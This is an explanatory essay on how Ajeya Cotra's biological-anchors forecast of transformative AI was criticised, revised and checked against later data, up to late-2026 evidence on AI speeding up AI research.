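| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

By 2060, according to the model, developers will be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they will have had forty years to solve other problems. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if they had not built TAI by then. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but lowered it to 50% to allow for the burden of proof.

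This is a better argument for the late dates than for the early ones. If a costly method would work by 2060, then TAI should arrive by 2060 or sooner, but we can't infer how much sooner. Karnofsky admitted that his case against short timelines rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and, again, on the burden of proof. His refusal to go above 50% for 2036 therefore depended less on the anchors than the table might suggest.

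Cotra treated her result as a central estimate on balance, not purely as an upper limit. She recognised that ways of building AI that needed less computation could make her dates too late, and some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that the dates were too late for this reason. But she also saw reasons why they could be too early. Yudkowsky was therefore criticising a use of the model that she had endorsed, even if Karnofsky preferred another.

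Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also had different readers in mind. Karnofsky wanted to persuade people who assumed that TAI was too remote to think about, while Yudkowsky was tired of being told to move his own, earlier date towards 2050. They hardly disagreed about whether the report gave people with earlier dates a reason to change them. Karnofsky wrote that someone who expected TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find no argument in Bio Anchors for changing their mind, and that he knew several people who had read the report and still had median estimates of fifteen years or less.

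The real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky was about whether the expensive method would work, since a method sets an upper limit only if it succeeds when somebody pays for it. Yudkowsky considered the claim that it would succeed tentative and probably false. Karnofsky considered something close to that claim tentative but probably true, and noted that Yudkowsky had spent little of his essay on the question. Neither settled it. Lin raised a similar question the following April, when she asked whether even evolution's computation would be enough.

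A commenter argued that Karnofsky had missed the point, because evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that we can't estimate how much computation one needs from how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that one search could still need no more computation than the other, even if the two were very different. He thought it was reasonable to guess that people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had, though he agreed that this was partly intuition.

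### Alexander's verdict

Alexander reviewed the exchange in February 2022. He explained Yudkowsky's objection by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that can travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship will be able to do so when it is as big as the Moon, which he takes to be 350 kilometres across. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will reach the Moon's size in 2052. Alexander had chosen the numbers to get Cotra's date, and remarked that this was easy and fun.

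He also worried that Cotra's methods agreed too well. Her estimates of the computation needed ranged over 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. A survey of 352 AI experts, done before her report, had given a median of 2062, and Metaculus forecasters had recently said 2052, though some of them might have read her work. The agreement could mean that different methods were converging on the truth, or that people were adjusting their answers until they sounded sensible.

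The anchors give similar dates partly because of simple arithmetic. At Cotra's growth rates, ignoring her limits on that growth, the gap between the compute developers need and the compute they can afford shrinks by a factor of ten about every two and a half years. Two anchors that differ by a factor of a million therefore give dates only about fifteen years apart. The agreement looks impressive mainly because orders of magnitude sound large, and it is weak evidence that any of the anchors is right.

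Alexander found two points on Cotra's side persuasive. The first was Christiano's table comparing natural and human designs. Its estimates spanned five orders of magnitude, but they suggested that nature's advantage is usually limited and that a forecaster can allow for it. The second was Shulman's idea that new methods appear once there is enough computing power for them. If both were right, the brain was a reasonable starting point for a forecast.

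The report and Yudkowsky's critique hardly changed Scott Alexander's mind about the date. He wrote of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it." He had based his existing view on the Metaculus forecast, the expert survey and the opinions of people he trusted, and Cotra's date was already close to their average. He didn't move towards Yudkowsky's view either, because Yudkowsky had not given a probability distribution over dates.

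Alexander also doubted that an earlier date would change what anyone did. He argued that funders would eagerly pay for good alignment research whether it took five years or thirty, so nobody had to choose between the two. He was probably right about the foundation, because its priorities depended on whether there was a plausible case for TAI within thirty years, and both Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's allowed for one. The date might still have mattered a great deal to a researcher choosing a single project.

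### Continued progress in hardware

In 2022, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist raised another objection. As Alexander later described it on Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist thought the whole model rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. If that continues for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. The anchors then add little to the conclusion that TAI will arrive this century.

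The spreadsheet makes this possible to test. In Cotra's best-guess version, the price of computing falls nearly nine-million-fold before it reaches its limit. With less progress, the chance of TAI by 2100 is much lower:

| Total fall in the price of computing | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold (Cotra's best guess) | 78% |

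If computing never gets cheaper, better algorithms and bigger budgets are not enough to make the medium-horizon anchor affordable at its median. Even after all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed for, the median requirement is 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which would cost $300 trillion at 2020 prices. Her spending limit in 2100 is about $2 trillion. The short-horizon anchor, at $3 trillion, is slightly over that limit. Of the six anchors, only the lifetime anchor becomes affordable at its median, in about 2032 instead of 2028. The rest of the 34% comes from the chance that the other requirements are well below their medians.

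Nostalgebraist was right that more than half of the probability for this century depends on cheaper hardware. The objection matters much less for early dates. At Cotra's rate of price decline, computing would become 860 times cheaper by about 2044. If prices stopped falling then, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would stay roughly the same, but the median would move from 2052 to near the end of the century. The early chances would be somewhat lower in Cotra's spreadsheet, because prices there fall more slowly as they approach their limit.

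Alexander never fully understood why this was supposed to be a flaw. He replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. Once you accept that hardware will improve, the model is still useful for estimating when it will have improved enough. By 2026, he expected AGI to arrive before Moore's law ended, which would make the issue unimportant. But he agreed with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had also warned readers, almost as an aside, about Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress.

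The blogger Dan Luu repeated the hardware objection in an essay on the poor record of past futurists, which the forum user Linch (2022) shared that September in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Luu misread the figures, thinking that a 144-fold fall in prices gave a 34% chance of TAI and that a further sixfold fall raised it to 52%, which would have meant that the model was nonsense. Christiano, who was by then married to Cotra and warned that he might be biased, pointed out that 34% was the result with no fall in prices. Each tenfold fall adds about six percentage points, as expected from a model that spreads its probability over some twenty orders of magnitude. Luu corrected the error.

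He had also complained that Cotra chose the limit on hardware progress without being an expert on semiconductors or computer design. Christiano accepted that she was not an expert, but thought basic physics ruled out much higher limits and ordinary technological progress ruled out much lower ones. The remaining uncertainty was still large, but he considered it small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation training would take.

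### Critics with no tie to the funder

No academic or machine-learning researcher who was clearly independent of the foundation and the community around it appears to have written a critique of similar depth. Nearly everyone who examined the model closely was already writing about AI risk or forecasting, often on the same two forums. Luu was less connected to that community, but he discussed Bio Anchors only in an appendix.

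A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* drew on the field he knew best, natural language processing, which builds systems that work with human language. He said that many of the field's younger researchers did not think computing power was the main problem. They thought that their tests were bad and that a good score was weak evidence that a system could do anything useful. GPT-3 could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable supply of examples for the hardest kinds of work. He thought Cotra had left this problem almost entirely out of her model.

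Another commenter replied that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on the computation for one training run could pay 2,000 trained professionals another $1 billion to collect examples and build practice tasks for five years. He added that anyone still worried could raise Cotra's 10% chance that every anchor is too low. The first commenter answered that the data that people know how to buy is mostly the easy kind, such as translated sentences and labelled videos. Neither estimated how long it would take to produce the harder kind, so the objection gave readers a reason to doubt 2050 but no alternative date.

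## Cotra's 2022 revision and what followed it

In early August 2022, two years after finishing most of the report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI (TAI) from about 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she said that no single event had changed her mind and that she was writing partly because a couple of people had asked for her current view.

The new figures were her personal probabilities. In 2020 these had been close to the model's output, though they varied from day to day.

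| TAI by | Cotra in 2020 | Cotra in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | not given | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | not given | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra's forecast changed most for early dates. Her probability that TAI arrives by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds, from 3:17 to 7:13. She took this to mean that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds of TAI by 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5. Because the foundation cared most about early dates, the shift in her median from 2050 to 2040 somewhat understates the change.

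### Automating AI research first

Cotra's most important reason for the revision was that she had changed her mind about what the first transformative model would have to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. For example, if researchers were ten years away from knowing how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would shorten that to one year.

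Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. AI development also looked unusually well suited to short-horizon training. Developers could train a model on all public code, companies' private code, and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas published biology papers leave out much of the thinking behind an experiment.

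Cotra's second reason followed from the first. In 2020, her main argument for long horizons had been that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She had since decided that the first transformative models might not need this ability, though she had seen hardly any evidence that developers could train a model that had it cheaply. A coding model that learned slowly could still speed up AI research enormously if most of its work resembled its training data, and models that learned efficiently could come later.

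Cotra wrote that this felt like a lower bar for TAI, but the change in definition explains only part of why her date moved forward. She also expected automated AI research to lead almost at once to automated science, and then to explosive technological progress. If she was right, the Industrial Revolution-sized change she had defined in 2020 would also come sooner. Anyone who doubts that this feedback loop will work has much less reason to accept her date of 2040.

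Some readers doubted this. One pointed out that researchers need computing power as well as time, especially for experiments on the largest models, so faster workers would still have to wait for the computers. Another expected automated researchers to find many small improvements but saw no reason why these would add up to a new way of learning.

### New evidence and other changes

Cotra listed seven reasons for shorter timelines, roughly in order of importance.

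| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Lower bar for TAI |
| The first transformative models need not learn efficiently | Consequence of the lower bar |
| Training might need no more computation than a very large language model | Modelling choice |
| Research speeds up as investment grows and AI helps | Modelling choice |
| Larger models kept improving | New evidence |
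| Some tests fell faster than forecasters expected | New evidence |
| A dollar bought more computation in 2020 than she had thought | Correction |

The third reason was that training TAI might take less computation than the short-horizon anchor implied. Cotra now gave significant weight to the possibility that it would take about as much as training a language model "to brain-ish sizes", perhaps with a little extra training. The short-horizon anchor had a median horizon of 32 seconds, while a language model gets feedback about once a second. Cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one reduces the computation 32-fold. At her 2020 growth rates, and ignoring her limits on algorithmic progress, that shortens the timeline by almost four years.

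The fourth reason was a change in how she thought about trends in hardware and algorithms. In 2020 she had extended past rates of progress into the future without giving them much thought. But those rates depend on how much people invest in research. If AI products make money, investment should grow faster than before. AI systems that fall short of TAI might also do some of the research.

Although it comes last on the list, this correction is large. Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly ten. Correcting this moves the forecast date about two and a half years earlier.

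Only two of the seven reasons came from watching what AI did after 2020, and Cotra treated both as fairly small. She had already assumed in her model that scaling would probably work, so two more years of success raised her confidence only modestly. She wasn't sure how much weight to give the test results. A reader noted that two of the four tests she had in mind accounted for most of the surprise, and that researchers had done well on them by using fairly simple methods and massive amounts of computation.

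Cotra could therefore have made most of the revision in 2020, using evidence she already had. The original date looks less solid than its 169-page derivation might suggest, because she brought it forward ten years, mainly by rethinking the question.

### Reasons for a later date

Cotra also had reasons to expect TAI later, though she thought they were much weaker. She was somewhat surprised that companies had not done more with language models. She had been looking for assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and for coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after her revision.

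Another reason was the finding, discussed in Shah's newsletter, that developers had been training language models on too little data. Cotra's 2020 formula gave about two data points per parameter for a brain-sized model, while the newer rule calls for about 20. Ten times as much data means ten times as much computation, which roughly cancels the gain from her correction to the price of computing. A reader objected that discovering a better way to train models could hardly delay TAI, since developers could keep using the old way. This is a good objection because the finding also gave developers a reason to build smaller models than Cotra had assumed.

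She still rejected some ideas popular among people with very short timelines. She didn't expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would make AI suddenly much more general. She also put only about a 15% chance on someone training TAI for less than $10 billion, and a similar chance on a relatively small company doing it.

A reader calculated that Cotra's numbers imply almost a 4% chance of TAI per year in the late 2030s but only 1% per year in the 2040s. Cotra attributed the drop to spending on very large training runs, which was growing quickly because it had started so low. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced TAI by the 2040s or 2050s, she replied, developers would find it hard to keep increasing their spending, and progress would slow. She was not sure exactly how this would work out. A reader answered that her numbers made sense only if the slowdown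 came right around 2040, and that accounting for uncertainty about its timing would give a smoother curve.

One reader doubted that governments would let AI take over decisions from managers and officials without regulating it. He noted that they had restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and that chip factories are expensive and easy to find. If regulation delayed TAI by twenty years, he argued, forecasts that left it out would all look inaccurate. Another reader expected governments to act too late. Cotra had earlier acknowledged that regulation might cause a near-term delay, but the 2020 model did not include it.

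Cotra also worried about her own biases. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, which gave her a motive to change her mind too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said her dates were too early, and admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been.

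### Whom she credited

Where she explained her reasons for the revision, Cotra thanked Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo. Shulman and Christiano had defended her approach against Yudkowsky, and Davidson was a colleague. Kokotajlo was the only one of the four who had published a substantial criticism of her numbers. She credited discussions with him about what short-horizon training could look like, not his thought experiment about 12 extra orders of magnitude of computation.

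Davidson was then working on the model of AI takeoff that he published in 2023. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Alexander wrote that Cotra moved to 2040 partly because she had read it. This fits her fourth reason, because in Davidson's model AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. The public criticism may have influenced her in ways she didn't mention, but the people she named were mostly ones she could talk to directly.

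### How the new date travelled

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on August 3, linked to Cotra's post and told people to read or at least skim it. A reader asked Stein-Perlman to put "median" or "~15% probability by 2030" in the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040. He replied that he had removed "median" because it made the title too long for the front page. Anyone who read only the title therefore saw the change in date but missed the larger change at the early end of the forecast.

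Few if any organisations seem to have publicly replaced 2050 with 2040, partly because so few had used the 2050 date. Redwood Research and METR had cited the report, but not for its date. Open Philanthropy came closest to an official correction in 2024, when it listed the 2022 post next to the original report.

The 2020 version also remained easier to work with because Cotra published no new spreadsheet with the revision, so Hobbhahn was still changing the 2020 inputs a few months later. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* used the older date in December 2025, though it was about what the foundation had believed around 2020. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten still treated the 2050s as the report's headline prediction and mentioned 2040 as a later change, adding that Cotra's timelines were "probably even shorter now".

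### Shorter again

Some time after the revision, Cotra compared her dates with those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in a reply on LessWrong. They were forecasting a weaker milestone than TAI, and her answer implied a 25% chance of reaching it by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model had given TAI about a 5% chance by 2028 and 10% by 2032. Because the milestones differ, comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates the change in her forecast. One commenter thought the difference in milestones added about two years to his own median.

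She also began to make predictions that she could check within a year. In December 2024, as part of a survey, she forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. She overestimated most benchmark scores but underestimated revenue. She predicted that leading AI companies would be earning about $17 billion a year by then, and they were earning about $30.5 billion. She still came third out of more than 400 people in the survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

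In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on October 20, 2025, Cotra argued that the world might be approaching an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. She was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. By March 2026 she had moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, where she works on risk assessment.

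On January 14, 2026, Cotra published her predictions for the year. One was about METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent completes about half the time. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026, but she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed.

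Cotra revised the software forecast in less than two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on March 5, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. But of 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four every time. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

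She traced the mistake partly to her choice of trend. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach a little over 16 hours by the end of 2026. During 2025 alone they had doubled every three and a half months, a rate that would bring them to 54 hours. Cotra had mostly relied on the slower trend and added a few hours in case progress had sped up.

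*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* also takes up a question from the 2020 report, whether long tasks are mostly chains of short steps. Cotra observed that several people can't usefully divide the work of fixing one bug, but they can divide a month-long project. An AI that reliably handles two weeks of work might therefore be able to work with other AIs on projects of almost any length. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might take two months. Still, she could no longer find a solid trend showing that automated AI research was not coming soon. A few other forecasters had told her that her 10% for 2026 seemed a bit high, but it now seemed about right to her again.

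### Dates for automated AI research

A month later, in *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warned that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. She proposed three stages for automating any field. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress without human help. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the field would go faster without people, as is already the case in computer chess.

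Farming has not reached even the first stage, because modern farms would lose most of their output without machines but would produce nothing without farmers. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, and thought parity could follow a couple of years later. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of a post by Greenblatt, gives her date for parity as early 2030, about a year before his median. Parity differs from TAI, but it is close to what she considered sufficient in 2022, when her median was 2040.

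In November 2026 Cotra saw evidence that the process was already under way. METR had spent several months examining how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not fully check the conclusion. Cotra had not worked on the investigation or seen the full version.

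The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that to double the overall pace of progress, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more. Progress comes from more computation and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of two to three.

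Researchers also need computation for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast without more experiments, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised the required speedup to about ten times because researchers need more effort to keep the same pace as they use up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a speedup of about twelve times. Her calculation accounts for the reader's 2022 objection that computation would hold research back, and still allows for a large acceleration.

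Cotra wrote that if the acceleration kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. This is a much weaker claim than a median forecast, since it holds only if progress compounds faster than new ideas become harder to find. She still thought the findings implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

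Kokotajlo's group went further. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on November 10 that in 2027 AI would reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group's agreement with Cotra is weaker support than it may seem, because both relied on METR's findings and Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on her post.

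## How the forecast has fared since 2020

By early 2026, few forecasters still expected transformative AI (TAI) around 2050. That February, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that people who gave later dates mostly expected current methods to fail. Nobody has built TAI, so it is too early to know how far off Cotra's median was. But she also forecast how fast spending, prices and algorithms would change, and there is now enough data to check those forecasts.

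### The growth rates

The most useful comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's takeoff model. Crox took his growth rates from Epoch AI, which had measured trends after 2020 and studied companies' plans for the next few years. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the physical computation in the largest training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Each figure is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

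| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 2.4 | 10.7 |

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's distribution for TAI was near 10^35, twelve orders of magnitude higher. Growth of 2.4 times a year closes that gap in about 32 years, which gives her median of 2052, while growth of 10.7 times a year closes it in about 12 years, by 2032. One sentence in Alexander's essay gives 3.6 as the rate Cotra expected, but that is Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone. If she had expected 3.6, her median would have been about 2042.

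Alexander blamed algorithmic progress for most of the error. It was the largest single source, but the other three inputs together contributed nearly as much. The twelve orders of magnitude take 16 years if you correct only algorithmic progress, and 18 years if you correct only the other three. Most of the improvement from those three comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra had left out.

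Training runs can't keep getting longer at that rate. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. If their length grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, they would last a full year by about 2029. If they then stopped getting longer, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year.

At the new rates, the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2031, compared with 2044 in the earlier hand calculation. This assumes that the largest run of 2025 used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, as Cotra expected, and that runs get longer for three more years and then stay the same length. With her limit on how far better algorithms can reduce the requirement, the date is about 2037, because at the faster rate the requirement reaches that limit in 2026.

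Crox's own result was 2030, but the new growth rates account for only part of the change. In the version of Davidson's model he started from, AI could do essentially all the world's economic tasks in 2040. Epoch AI's rates moved that date to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He called this second change the more debatable one. It matters for Alexander's verdict because it concerns how much computation is needed, not how quickly developers get it.

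### What the model got right

Cotra's boldest forecast about the industry was that the cost of the largest training run would rise about a thousandfold in five years, from a starting point of about $1 million to $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025, and that the run used more than 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's forecast was somewhat high, but within a factor of three.

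Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, considered the same question in 2022 and gave far lower figures than Cotra, even though they had two more years of evidence. Shah had treated her spending path as close to an upper limit. The spending row in the table is a little unfair to Cotra because its 1.4 is the growth she expected after 2025. For the five years before that, she had forecast a fourfold rise every year.

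Cotra's price forecast also did well. Computing became cheaper slightly faster than she expected, though Barnett had thought her forecast was probably too optimistic. That trend has since become less reliable. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported in July 2026 that the price of a given amount of computation had fallen by around 30% a year for a decade, but that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December. Wiblin thought the likely reason was that demand for AI was growing even faster than the supply of computing power, which was tripling every year. Cotra's model can't represent this because its price curve doesn't respond to demand.

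Alexander also credited Cotra for her basic approach, which assumed that developers would make AI much more capable mainly by training larger versions of existing networks, and that effective compute would be a good measure of their progress. Both assumptions were far from obvious in 2020. Alexander had found the approach "deeply unintuitive" at the time and thought it had held up.

### How the error in algorithmic progress arose

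Cotra assumed that the computation needed to train TAI would halve every two to three and a half years. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year means halving it every seven and a half months. Some critics think Epoch AI's method overstates progress, but even half the estimated rate would be faster than Cotra's.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers have already made most of the easiest improvements on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, but have many more left to find on hard ones.

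The study itself contained a hint of this. In a comment on Alexander's essay, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found halving times between 25 days and six months on other tasks. Cotra started from the 16-month figure for AlexNet and raised it. She had reasonable arguments for doing so, but the change made her estimate less accurate.

Schneider-Joseph also criticised how Cotra estimated the efficiency of 2020's algorithms. Her comparisons of human designs with nature's would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they don't measure how good machine learning was in 2020. This matters more the faster algorithms improve. A five-year error in judging how advanced they are changes the compute requirement by a factor of about four at Cotra's rate of improvement, but by more than 200 at Epoch AI's. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander said he hadn't heard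 this point before and asked whether everyone had missed it. Schneider-Joseph commented that people had identified the problem by 2022.

Among the early critics, Nostalgebraist and Yudkowsky distrusted Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo thought the compute needed to train transformative AI might fall faster than she assumed, but he disagreed with her more about how much was needed to begin with.

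Hobbhahn came closest, because he gave a number. He expected the requirement to halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or progress of 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. His estimate was in the right direction but still closer to Cotra's rate than to Epoch AI's.

Hobbhahn had also objected that Cotra used fixed values for prices and algorithms. Alexander now thinks that if she had used probability distributions instead, a formal test might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. Cotra did vary that input, but in the test she described to Filan she set it to zero, and actual progress was faster than she had assumed.

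### Faster progress in 2026

New data suggest that even Epoch AI's rates may be too low for 2026. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In Cotra's framework, loss falls because effective compute grows.

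The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

Something was probably holding the old trend down. Faster growth in effective compute than the table shows can't explain the new trend by itself, because if tenfold growth a year produced the old trend, the new one would require growth of about ten million times a year.

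gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and then solved the problem around March 2026. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. On this view, the steep part of the curve is mostly a company catching up. Two lost years at the old rate would account for a fall of only 0.044, while the new trend implies a fall of about 0.12 between February and November. But if the failures themselves had slowed the old trend, the true backlog was larger, so this arithmetic doesn't rule out gw's explanation. If gw is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again.

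The other possibility is that algorithms are improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks that using computation more efficiently is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress was even further off than the table shows.

Loss also doesn't measure part of what has changed. On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on this second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

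### The models that came after

Davidson's 2023 model is the most direct successor. His own summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, says that Bio Anchors inspired the framework. A longer summary on the website of Open Philanthropy gives the central equation:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Cotra's model had the same three parts. She counted better algorithms as reducing the computation needed, while Davidson counted them as increasing the computation available, but the two methods are equivalent.

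Davidson then added two ways for progress to speed up, which Alexander explained in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*: impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, and AI begins to help with AI research. Cotra's curves did not depend on what AI could do. Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He kept roughly her rate of algorithmic progress, so his model had the same main error.

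The AI Futures Model, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, also tracks effective compute until it reaches a threshold, but doesn't base it on the brain. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimates how much effective compute this takes by extending trends in what AI systems can do.

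One of those trends is how much AI speeds up the engineers. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo thought that AI made them about twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. The extra speed would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the engineers' unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The group also made estimates from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three trends measure the progress of the same few companies' models.

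Thomas Kwa published a simpler version, with only eight parameters, in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. It put the automation of 99% of AI research at about 2032. The other models' dates are 2030 for Crox and about 2028 for Kokotajlo as of mid-2026, but all three dates are for different milestones, none of which is TAI.

People disagree about whether this work builds on Cotra's. Kokotajlo says it does, and wrote in a comment on Alexander's essay that her framework had heavily influenced him, Leopold Aschenbrenner (who wrote *Situational Awareness*), and many others. A critic on LessWrong replied to the essay with a post arguing that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to throw out the biological anchors. The critic wrote that estimating how much computation AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

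Later models kept Cotra's method of projecting available computing power from spending, prices and algorithms, but dropped or replaced her method of estimating how much transformative AI would require. The part they kept was largely the part Yudkowsky had objected to least, since he had accepted in 2021 that anyone could plot available computing power on a graph. Putting that projection together in a form that other people could correct was still useful.

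### Whether the method was sound

Alexander concluded that Cotra had done almost everything correctly but that one bad estimate had ruined the result. He thought the report's history should encourage forecasters, because correcting two numbers, or even one, would have made it look prescient.

The critic on LessWrong thought she deserved no such credit. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each guess is only slightly wrong. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in random directions, some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. But if one of the numbers describes something the forecaster doesn't understand, it can be off by any amount, and careful work on the other four doesn't help. The critic thought the computation needed for AGI was such a number.

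Alexander had defended the anchors by pointing out that the highest and lowest cancel out. He wrote that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. The critic found this alarming and compared it to an economist's forecast for next year that gave some weight to the Second Coming and some to the arrival of generous aliens. The fact that those two cancelled out would be no reason to trust the rest of the forecast more.

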